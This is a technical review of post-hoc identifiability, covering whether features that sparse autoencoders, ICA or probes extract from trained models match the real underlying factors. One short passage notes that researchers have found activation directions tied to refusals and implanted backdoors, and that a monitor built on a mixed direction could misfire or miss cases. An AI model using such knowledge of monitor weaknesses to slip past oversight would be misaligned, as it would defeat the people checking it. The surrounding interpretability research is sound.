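# Post-hoc identifiability: checking whether features found in an already-trained model are the right ones

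## Why features found in a finished model need checking

Hidden quantities behind the data are identifiable when the data and method together determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as their order or units. Statisticians met the problem of determining such quantities uniquely decades ago in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few unobserved causes. The problem has returned with neural networks because researchers now extract directions from the internal activity of trained models and interpret them as real quantities, such as the language of a sentence or the position of an object. Training does not specify these quantities. A language model learns to predict the next word, and an image model may learn to rebuild its input. Either can do its task well while its internal numbers blend several real quantities.

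### Factors, encoders and the basic definition

A photograph of a red car is the product of several factors: the kind of object, its colour, where it stands and how the light falls. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an appeal for closer ties between theory and practice, compare the process behind such a photograph to a renderer that takes the factors as input and outputs the image. The full data-generating process first draws values for the factors (a red car on the left, a blue one in the middle), and then the renderer turns them into an observation.

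A trained model runs in the opposite direction. Its encoder takes the observation and computes a representation, which is the list of numbers at some layer. One coordinate of a learned or extracted representation is a code, and a feature is a code or a direction that someone proposes as standing for something meaningful. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, state the standard definition in these terms. Write z for the factors, g for the generator (the renderer), x = g(z) for the observation and f for the encoder. The encoder identifies the factors if

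f(g(z)) = h(z) for every z,

where h belongs to a class of changes fixed in advance. In words, encoder after generator equals an allowed change. Suppose the class contains reorderings and rescalings, and the factors are a disc's position and its brightness. Codes equal to minus three times the brightness and twice the position pass. A code equal to position plus brightness fails, though it could pass under a looser class. Some freedom of this kind is unavoidable: as Reizinger and colleagues point out, red-green-blue values and hue-saturation-value coordinates describe the same colour equally well.

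In the older, statistical form of the definition, a model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a coin. A real coin with one parameter, the probability of heads, is identifiable because enough tosses determine the value. If a computer instead simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is zero or more, the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same coin as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. The problem is in the model, so neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can distinguish the two settings.

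### Two factors and a rotation

The same defect appears in representations, and two factors are enough to show it. Take pictures of a single disc, where z₁ sets the horizontal position and z₂ the brightness, each an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

in which only the distance from the origin matters. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

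u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ each have mean zero and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, and for jointly normal quantities zero covariance means independence. So u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normal quantities, with the same density as z₁ and z₂.

The codes are much worse as descriptions of the disc. Moving the disc one unit to the right without changing its brightness raises both codes by 0.71. Each code has a correlation of 0.71, in absolute value, with each factor. The representation is entangled, meaning that each code mixes several factors.

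This cannot be detected from the pictures alone. For the rotated factors, a second generator can turn u₁ and u₂ back by 45 degrees and then render as before. It produces the same picture in every case, so the distribution of pictures is also the same, and any measure of how well a model fits the data is equal for both generators. Reconstruction error does not distinguish the original factors from the rotated ones either. If an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input to codes and rebuilds the input from them) uses the rotated codes, its decoder can reverse the rotation, which leaves the error unchanged. More pictures would not help, and the same argument holds for any other angle.

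Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the general case, for any number of normal factors and any rotation. They add that variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, two popular families of image generators, usually start from independent normal factors and so have the same problem.

### What observations alone cannot settle

The example depends on the round shape of the normal distribution. Two independent factors with uniform distributions fill a square instead. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, the codes are no longer independent, because u₂ must be zero when u₁ is at its maximum. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore searches for the rotation that makes the codes as independent as possible. In practice, it looks for the directions whose values are least like a normal distribution, because a sum of independent quantities tends to look more normal than its parts.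 If the observations are a linear mixture of independent, non-normal factors, with as many factors as measurements, ICA recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale. Darmois and Skitovich worked out the underlying mathematics in the 1950s.

Rendering a picture is not a linear mixture, however, and the guarantee does not hold for general mixtures. Darmois showed why in 1952, with a construction that Hyvärinen and colleagues retell. Given any two measurements, such as people's height and weight, one can replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together still determine weight. Height and this percentile therefore qualify as two independent factors. But one could also start with weight, or with an arbitrary blend of height and weight,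 and construct an independent partner for it, so independence alone cannot determine which pair is right.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed in general that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen describes their 1999 journal paper as showing that the solution is highly non-unique when the data have no temporal structure, and that strongly restricting the mixing can make it unique again.

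The problem arose again in machine learning research on disentanglement, the attempt to learn representations in which each code follows one factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any two or more independent factors with a density can be transformed invertibly in infinitely many ways that leave their joint distribution unchanged but make every new quantity depend on every old one. Suppose an unsupervised method finds a representation that separates the original factors perfectly. A second generator, built on the transformed factors, produces the same observations, and the same representation is completely entangled relative to those factors. The representation cannot separate both sets of factors, and the method, which saw only the observations, cannot tell which set produced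 them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later paper on the same theorem, points out that this holds even with infinite data, where ordinary supervised methods converge on the right answer. It concludes that recovering the factors requires either supervision, explicit or implicit, or built-in preferences for some solutions over others.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six settings each, with 50 random starts, on seven image data sets whose factors they knew. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but they found no reliable way to pick these out without the labels. The difficulty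 of recognising a good result without labels carries over to today's language models, though the failure rates do not, because these were small models trained on simple images.

### Recovery by design and recovery afterwards

Theorists responded by adding information that the observations alone lack, such as their order in time. If the factors evolve independently, each must be independent of the others' past values as well as their present ones, so every time lag adds a condition that a wrong solution has to meet. An observed side variable, such as a class label or the number of a recording segment, adds conditions in a similar way, provided the factors' distributions differ enough between classes or segments. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that such additions restore uniqueness, up to a separate transformation of each factor. Labels for the factors, or interventions that change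 one factor at a time, can also restore it. In all these cases, researchers chose the data and the training objective in order to recover the factors.

Post-hoc work begins after a model has been trained, when researchers can no longer design the training to make its factors identifiable. The model was trained for prediction or reconstruction, and nothing in that objective guaranteed a unique answer about the factors. Researchers can still gather labels or vary inputs, but only to examine the representation that training has already produced. Joshi and colleagues say identifiability is most needed in post-hoc settings.

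The number of factors is also unknown, and there may be no single correct number. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor in a circuit, which has four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A representation that tracks voltage captures something real, and so does one that keeps only temperature and current. The right description depends on the purpose. Language has far more possible factors, and nobody has listed them.

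One could change the model instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes fine-tuning a language model so that its activations become sums of nearly perpendicular directions, which makes the decomposition unique. It also describes training a model with most connections set to zero, which yields simpler mechanisms but lowers performance and takes more computing power. Neither method helps someone who has to understand an existing model without changing it.

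People act on post-hoc features, so mistakes in identifying them can have practical effects. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two uses of features for language identity. One system removes language-related features from text embeddings so that a search finds matching content in any language. Another line of work edits a model's activations to make it answer in a chosen language. If a feature labeled "language" also carried topic, the search would lose part of the content, and the edited model could change the subject. Such errors matter more in monitoring. Researchers have found directions associated with refusals and with implanted backdoors, and an alarm based on a direction that mixes several concepts could go off for the wrong reason or miss the case it was meant to catch.

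### How researchers extract the features

The standard tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. Let a be an activation, the vector of numbers at one layer for one word. The SAE computes

c = σ(W a + b), â = D c + b′.

The first equation turns the activation into codes c, many of which the function σ sets to zero. The second rebuilds the activation as a sum of the columns of D, each weighted by its code. D is called the dictionary, and each column is an atom, a direction in activation space. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the activation space has dimensions. Barez and colleagues give four to eight times as many as the usual size for a model's middle layers. For a French sentence about tennis, researchers hope that one active atom stands for French and another for tennis.

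Training adjusts W, D, b and b′ to make the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖c‖₁

as small as possible. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the codes, and the constant λ sets how heavily they count. Researchers usually hold every atom at length one, since otherwise the network could shrink its codes and lengthen its atoms, lowering the penalty with no real gain in sparsity. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest codes for each activation, with k often between 32 and 150.

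Neither reconstruction nor sparsity directly measures whether a dictionary has recovered the true factors. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat recovery of a specified hidden structure as a separate outcome, and note that only synthetic studies can compare the result with a known dictionary. Sparsity can help rule out rotated solutions, because rotating sparse codes generally makes them less sparse, but it identifies the true factors only if those factors are sparse and combine by addition. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that the efficient dictionary is unique under assumptions of this kind, but warn that the theorem does not show that such atoms exist in real models. Repeated training runs often produce different dictionaries, and Barez and colleagues advise treating SAE features as one of several valid approximate decompositions.

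Independent component analysis (ICA) takes less compute than training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied it to three language models. They rescaled the activations to remove correlations, then searched for the directions along which the activations were least normally distributed. These directions were competitive with publicly released SAEs on a test of how well a few features predict known concepts. The two methods found overlapping but different directions in the same models, so at least some of the directions each finds depend on the choice of method.

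A labelled probe starts with a concept chosen by the researcher, who collects examples with and without it and trains a simple classifier on the model's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, probes often detect their target concept better than SAEs do. But probes need labels for each concept and cannot discover one that nobody thought of. A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the direction the probe found.

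Without access to the true concepts, nobody can directly evaluate whether a method has recovered them. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) make this point about SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, but it applies to all three methods. Evaluators therefore have to check indirectly. They first decide which factors they want and which changes they will tolerate, then look for any theoretical guarantee that covers the model. Where labels exist, they can score the features against them, and they can learn how far to trust that score by running trials on data with known factors and on random controls. They can also repeat the extraction to test whether the same features reappear, and intervene on a feature to test whether changing it has the effect that its label predicts.

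## Deciding what is to be recovered, and how exactly

The same feature can pass one sound test and fail another because the tests compare it with different things. Suppose a network has learned to give a warning whenever the disc in a picture comes close to the left or right edge. If the disc's position z₁ runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, the warning depends only on the distance to the nearest edge, 1 − |z₁|. A researcher then extracts a direction that follows this distance exactly. The direction matches what the network computes, but if positions are spread evenly over the frame, it has zero correlation with z₁, and anyone scoring it against position would discard it.

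To avoid such confusion, evaluators have to decide what the feature should match, which differences are acceptable, and how detailed the description of the data should be.

### What the feature should match

In the example, position is a factor of the world, while distance to the edge is a variable that the network uses. Some researchers don't aim to recover either and only want a decomposition that comes out the same each time. The word "feature" doesn't specify which of these is meant. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object called features: single neurons, directions in activation space, SAE atoms, and components of circuits (subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour). It attributes the ambiguity to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

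Each target needs its own kind of evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, grades claims about a feature on six levels. A successful probe is enough for levels near the bottom, which concern whether the representation contains the feature. Levels near the top concern what the feature does in the network, so researchers have to intervene on it and measure how the behaviour changes. Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

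A repeatable decomposition is a more modest target, but it has practical value. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that when dictionaries differ between training runs, the same edit to an extracted "concept" changes the activations differently with each dictionary, which complicates steering the model.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the factors

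Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give separate definitions for repeatability and correctness, and both definitions leave room for small errors. Let θ stand for a network's parameters and f_θ for the encoder that they define. Consider all the parameter settings that make the expected training loss as small as possible. Let H be the class of allowed changes, chosen so that every change in it can be undone and any two in succession also belong to it. The training set-up is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to H if, for any two of these best settings θ and θ′, some h in H satisfies

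‖f_θ − h ∘ f_θ′‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the largest distance between the two representations over the data, ignoring inputs of probability zero. When ε = 0, retraining alters the representation only by an allowed change. A positive ε also allows a distortion of up to ε on each input.

For the structural kind, write z(x) for the factor values that make the observation x most probable. The set-up ε-nearly identifies the factors up to H if, for every best setting θ, some h in H satisfies

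‖h ∘ f_θ − z‖ ≤ ε.

When ε = 0, this is the standard definition of identifying the factors, with the allowed change moved to the other side of the equation. Both definitions describe the ideal case of unlimited data and perfect training.

If every run is close to the factors, the runs must also be close to one another. Suppose two encoders f and f′ each come within δ of the factors, after allowed changes h and h′. Then h ∘ f and h′ ∘ f′ lie within 2δ of each other. Undoing h gives

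‖f − h⁻¹ ∘ h′ ∘ f′‖ ≤ 2Cδ,

where C bounds how much an allowed change can stretch distances. Reorderings and sign flips stretch nothing, so C = 1, and two runs that are each within 0.1 of the factors differ by at most 0.2. If H also allows rescaling, one run may have its codes on a scale ten times that of the factors. C is then at least 10 and the bound is much weaker. The argument also works in reverse, as a refutation. If two runs differ by more than 2Cδ under every allowed change, at least one of them is further than δ from any given set of factors.

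Runs can agree with one another, however, and still be arbitrarily far from the factors. Suppose that activations carry the disc's position z₁ and brightness z₂ directly, each with variance 1, and that the two have a correlation of 0.5 because brighter discs tend to be further to the right. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variance, returns (z₁ + z₂)/√2 with variance 1.5 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 with variance 0.5. It returns these same directions every time, apart from their signs, yet each one mixes position and brightness in equal parts. An encoder that outputs zero for every picture is even more repeatable, but its output carries no information. Nelson and colleagues therefore have to add assumptions about the data-generating process to extend their results from consistent representations to correct ones.

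Reizinger and colleagues make much the same distinction, between absolute and relative identifiability. Absolute identifiability relates a learned representation to the ground truth. Relative identifiability relates two learned representations, which may come from networks that differ in design as well as in random initialization. The distinction matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that networks trained in different ways converge on effectively the same representation. Reizinger and colleagues note that this hypothesis concerns learned representations, whereas most identifiability theorems concern the ground truth. Networks that share most of their training data could also learn the same mixture of factors instead of separating them.

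### Which differences to forgive

Both definitions leave H open, and a result means little until someone fills it in. Joshi and colleagues describe three standard equivalence classes. With z₁ for the disc's position and z₂ for its brightness, an example of each is:

| Equivalence class | General form | Two codes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | h(z) = PDz, where P reorders the factors and D rescales each one | 2z₂ and −z₁ |
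| Elementwise nonlinear | Each code is a smooth, invertible function of one factor | exp(z₂) and z₁ + z₁³ |
| Affine | h(z) = Az + b, where the matrix A is invertible | z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ + 1 |

All three pairs of codes contain all the information about the disc, but they support different uses. In the permutation-and-rescaling pair, equal steps in a code mean equal steps in a factor. In the nonlinear pair, each code still follows a single factor and preserves its order, but the steps are uneven. For example, moving the disc from 0 to 1 raises z₁ + z₁³ by 2, and moving it from 1 to 2 raises it by 8. A threshold alarm would work on such a code, but an average of its values would be hard to interpret.

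The affine pair is entangled. Raising its first code by one while holding the second fixed moves the disc by half a unit and also brightens it by half a unit. A linear probe trained with labels can still recover the position z₁, which equals half the sum of the codes, minus one half. But this representation, as it stands, is unsuitable for reading or editing one code at a time.

Permutation and rescaling is the strictest class, and both the elementwise and affine classes contain it. Neither of those two contains the other, since cubing a factor is elementwise but not affine, and adding two factors is affine but not elementwise. Nelson and colleagues also use rigid changes (rotations, reflections and shifts) and signed permutations, which reorder codes and flip their signs. They consider signed permutations generally impossible to remove, because there is no natural rule for whether position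 should run from left to right or from right to left.

The choice of H has a large effect on measured agreement. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and expressed the average error as a fraction of the representation's diameter. The error was 0.382 when they allowed only a permutation, 0.206 with a rigid transformation and 0.175 with any linear map. Common evaluation scores also depend on a choice of H, which is often left unstated.

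Sparse dictionaries can call for a class outside the table. Peng and colleagues consider hierarchies, in which a child feature is active only when its parent is. Let a_F be the atom for food and a_P the atom for potatoes, with codes c_F and c_P. Then

c_F a_F + c_P a_P = (c_F + c_P) a_F + c_P (a_P − a_F).

The right-hand side is another dictionary with the same reconstruction. It uses no more atoms, and its food and potato codes are active on exactly the same sentences as before, but its potato direction is now "potatoes minus food", up to length. Both dictionaries work equally well for detecting sentences about potatoes. The difference matters when someone adds the potato atom to a model's activations, because the second version also subtracts the general food direction.

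### How finely to describe the data

Even with the target and the class fixed, there may be more than one correct list of factors. The resistor circuit of Joshi and colleagues makes this exact. Its temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V obey two laws:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), V = IR.

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α measures how strongly the resistance responds to temperature. If R₀ is 100 ohms, T₀ is 20 degrees and α is 0.004 per degree, then the resistance at 45 degrees is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes gives 11 volts.

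Joshi and colleagues define the effective dimensionality of a set of d factors under k independent smooth constraints as

d_eff = d − k.

For the circuit, this is 4 − 2 = 2. As long as some current flows, five of the six pairs determine the whole state. Temperature and current do, for example. So do current and voltage, because the ratio of voltage to current gives the resistance, which gives the temperature. Only temperature and resistance fail, because each determines the other but together they don't determine the current.

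Correlation between two factors does not reduce the effective dimensionality, as long as each can still vary somewhat while the other stays fixed. If a thermostat makes high temperatures tend to occur with low currents, for example, there are still two factors to recover, though the correlation makes them harder to tell apart.

In post-hoc work the number of codes rarely equals the number of factors, so the standard definition of identifiability does not apply directly. The extension by Joshi and colleagues covers partial recovery. Choose a set S of factors and an equally large set J of codes. The encoder f identifies the factors in S up to H if some h in H satisfies

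π_J(f(g(z))) = π_S(h(z)) for every z,

where g is the generator and π keeps only the coordinates in its set. In words, a few of the codes recover a few of the factors up to an allowed change, and the evaluator ignores the remaining codes. Suppose an encoder has six codes for the circuit, the second equal to 2T and the fifth to −3I. It identifies temperature and current up to permutation and rescaling, whatever the other four contain.

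Whether this counts as complete recovery depends on the laws relating the factors. Temperature and current are only two of the four factors, but they determine the other two. An encoder that recovers temperature and resistance also has two factors, but it has lost the current. Counting recovered factors does not distinguish these cases, and existing scores do not handle such redundancy reliably either.

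The definition also misses factors that several codes encode jointly. If two codes a₁ and a₂ satisfy V = √(a₁² + a₂²), the pair determines the voltage V exactly but neither code does alone, so the voltage would appear to be missing in a one-to-one comparison.

Joshi and colleagues add that the right level depends on the task, so nobody can determine it from the representation. An engineer worried about overheating needs temperature, while one sizing a power supply needs current and voltage. Both descriptions are correct, but a feature that exactly matches a variable in one may match none in the other.

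### Is there a true set of features?

The circuit's two laws at least connect all the correct lists. Nobody knows such laws for language, which may have no correct list at all. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find a model's basic features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the units do not break down into smaller parts.

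To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a small language model, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 atoms, and added two published SAEs for the larger model Gemma 2 2B. They moved atoms from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. For each atom of the larger dictionary, they computed its cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions) to the nearest atom of the smaller one. In GPT-2, adding atoms with a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so these atoms carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding atoms with a higher similarity tended to make it worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

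The dictionary of 1,536 contained 657 new atoms with no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's squared reconstruction error was 3.29 on inputs where that atom was active, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The smaller dictionaries had therefore missed some features altogether, besides describing others too coarsely.

Their second experiment tested atomicity by training another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each atom from about four directions, drawn from a dictionary of only 2,304. An atom for Albert Einstein split into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. An atom for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check that such splits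 made sense, they gave a language model descriptions of an atom's parts and asked it to pick the atom from five candidates. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 atoms, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Leask and colleagues attribute the compounds to the pressure for sparsity. Suppose every object has one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six atoms can describe every object, with two active for each. A larger dictionary has room for nine atoms, one for each combination, so only one needs to be active per object. Using the "blue square" atom is sparser than using "blue" and "square" together, but it adds no new information. A larger dictionary can thus add missing features while also merging features that a smaller one kept separate.

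The incompleteness result is the better supported of the two, because the reconstruction error measures it directly. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms' directions, so the parts it found leave much of each atom unexplained. Decomposing the Einstein atom into science and Germany also does not show that GPT-2 itself builds Einstein from those parts. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

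Peng and colleagues expect the opposite from larger dictionaries. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This takes one word instead of two when both are present, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Once trees and sidewalks also appear separately, having a word for each is more efficient.

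The two accounts rest on different assumptions. In the blue square example, colour and shape are either present or absent, so one compound atom can reproduce every blue square. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues requires that the strengths of the active features vary freely within each combination. If "blue" can be faint while "square" is strong, a single atom with a fixed direction cannot reproduce every case, and the compounds lose their advantage. Whether compounds have an advantage in practice therefore depends largely on whether real features are closer to being on or off, or to varying freely in strength.

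Peng and colleagues tested their account on two large text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in each of five larger SAEs, up to 131,072 atoms. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26 to 59% of atoms matched. They also followed features for words beginning with a particular letter. The general feature for "a" became harder to find as the SAEs grew, which is the splitting that others had reported, but it returned in the largest SAEs. It stayed easy to find across sizes when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active atoms per text as the largest ones.

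That last result suggests that some of the compounds appear because too few atoms are allowed to be active. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues had between 35 and 44 active atoms on average, and the number changed little from the second-smallest dictionary to the largest. Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. But the two groups also used different models, so this comparison cannot settle the dispute. About 30% of the atoms also failed to persist, and persistence shows only that dictionaries agree with each other.

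Researchers can ask for a unique answer without first resolving this, provided that they state their assumptions. Squires and Ravikumar treat concept extraction as the search for a generative model within a declared class, and ask whether the observed activations determine a single member of that class, up to changes such as relabelling. One of their examples shows how much the class matters. An activation takes the values u and v equally often. One explanation has two equally common concepts, c, which always produces u, and d, which always produces v. Another has a concept a that occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two cases out of three and v in the third, and a rarer concept b that always produces v. The second explanation gives u a probability of ¾ × ⅔ = ½, as the first does.

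The two explanations lead to different readings of the activation v. The first extractor returns d with certainty, and the second assigns probability 1/2 to each of a and b. No amount of data can show which explanation is correct. If the researcher assumes that concepts determine activations without noise, the second explanation is ruled out and the answer is unique up to the names of the concepts, but that answer depends on the assumption being true.

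The declaration can include the level of description. An extractor has five correct answers if it is asked for any two quantities that determine the circuit's state, but only one, apart from units and signs, if it is asked for temperature and current up to rescaling. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several SAE dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For an alarm that should go off when a model switches to French, the target could be the language that human readers assign to the text, the level could be whole languages rather than dialects, and evaluators could accept any code that rises steadily with the amount of French. Evaluators have to fix these terms before they see the results. Otherwise they can excuse a code that mixes French with tennis by switching to the affine class, or excuse one that responds only to French recipes by calling it a finer level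 of description.

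## Checking what theory guarantees for the model at hand

Once evaluators have fixed the target and the allowed changes, they can look for a theorem that covers their model. Several apply to ordinary classifiers and language models that nobody trained with identifiability in mind. Some guarantee only that a second training run would give a similar representation. Others guarantee recovery of the factors themselves, but only under assumptions about how the data arose. Evaluators can check only some of these assumptions once the model is trained.

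### Equal predictions

A language model ends with a simple step. Its last layer computes a vector f(x) for the text x so far, and the model stores another vector g(y), called an unembedding, for every token y (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Image classifiers have the same form, with classes in place of tokens. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities, their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

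The proof takes a few lines. Choose a reference token y₀ and divide the probability of y by that of y₀. The denominators cancel, which leaves

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

A second model f′, g′ with the same probabilities must give the same value for every x and y. If the representations have m coordinates, take m tokens besides y₀ and write their difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a matrix L, with L′ for the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible,

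f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ,

and A is the same for every x. The outputs determine the log-probability ratios, and each representation is a linear recoding of those ratios.

This is the affine class without the shift, so features can still be entangled. For example, one model could have separate codes for French and tennis, while the other has their sum and difference. Any linear probe that reads French from one model still has an exact counterpart in the other. The theorem also doesn't relate either model to the world, only the two models to each other.

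A user can check the form of the last layer from the architecture. They can check that L is invertible, known as the diversity condition, by computing its rank. The condition requires at least m + 1 tokens or classes. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand coordinates, so it has enough tokens. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fails the condition because its last layer has 2,048 coordinates but its standard ImageNet version has only 1,000 classes.

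In such a model, the 999 difference vectors span at most 999 dimensions. The other 1,049 or more dimensions of the representation have no effect on the predictions, so models with equal predictions can differ in them. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that a linear relation still holds on a subspace of the representation, which also allows comparison between models with different numbers of coordinates. A feature outside that subspace may be real, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it in another model.

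### Nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained models practically never have exactly equal outputs. The usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over x of

Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)],

with the sum over all tokens or classes y. It is zero when the outputs are equal, and the standard training loss pushes a model towards a small divergence from the data.

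A small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025). The divergence weights each log-ratio by a probability, so differences on unlikely answers barely affect it. Suppose two classifiers are almost certain that a picture shows a cat, but one gives "horse" a probability of e⁻²⁰ and the other e⁻³⁰. This adds only about 0.00000002 to the divergence, but their log-probabilities for "horse" differ by 10, and the representations have to reproduce that difference.

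The proof starts with a model whose inputs form clusters, one for each class, and builds a second model by shuffling the clusters together with their unembeddings. Lengthening the unembeddings in both models makes them assign ever more probability to the same top class, so the divergence approaches zero, while the two arrangements of clusters stay as different as before. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length grew from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation, which equals 1 when two representations are linear maps of each other, never rose above 0.001.

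Trained models can also perform similarly but have different representations. Two image classifiers with two-coordinate representations reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so they don't show that representations can differ when the divergence is small. Squeezing ten classes into two coordinates also forces arbitrary choices about which classes are neighbours. In synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations.

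The distance between two models' logits is a stricter measure that does give a guarantee. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) that a model turns into probabilities. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues centre each model's logits to sum to zero, then take the average squared distance between the two logit vectors, counting every token equally. They prove that a small distance implies a high canonical correlation, provided that the logits vary enough in every direction the representation uses. Anyone with two models that share a vocabulary can compute this distance on a sample of texts.

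They also work out what a small KL divergence implies about it. If no token ever gets a probability below τ, and τ is below 1/3, then

(logit distance)² ≤ [4(log τ)²/τ] × KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in brackets is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared distance above 23,000, so the bound has no practical use.

This matters for distillation, in which developers train a student model to copy a teacher's outputs. In an image experiment, a student trained on KL divergence lost concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher, while one trained on logit distance preserved them much better. A feature that passes its tests in the teacher therefore needs to be tested again in the student. Similar logits constrain more than the last layer. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) proves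 that two models with similar logits also respond similarly to small changes in each input token, if their responses vary smoothly and weaken with the distance between tokens.

### Middle layers

Researchers often extract features from a middle layer, which the later layers process nonlinearly, so the linear argument does not apply. Nelson and colleagues address this case in their work on statistical and structural identifiability. Let f compute the middle layer and g the rest of the network. Their Theorem 1 assumes that g is smooth and one-to-one, and that it changes distances between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction:

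‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖.

With L = 0.1, for example, a distance of 1 becomes something between 0.91 and 1.1. The theorem also assumes that the representations fill a convex region, one without gaps or dents, and that all optimal training runs give the same outputs. Any two runs then agree, up to a rigid map, with an error of at most

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ.

Δ is the diameter of the representation, the largest distance between any two of its points, and c depends only on the number of coordinates.

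Because the two runs produce the same outputs, the proof can apply one run's later layers, g, and then invert the other's, g′, to get a map T = g′⁻¹ ∘ g from the first run's representation to the second's. Each step distorts distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T distorts them by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². Since no two points are more than Δ apart, T changes any distance by at most (2L + L²)Δ. By a known theorem in geometry, such a map is within ε of one that preserves every distance exactly, which must be a rotation, a reflection, a shift or a combination of these.

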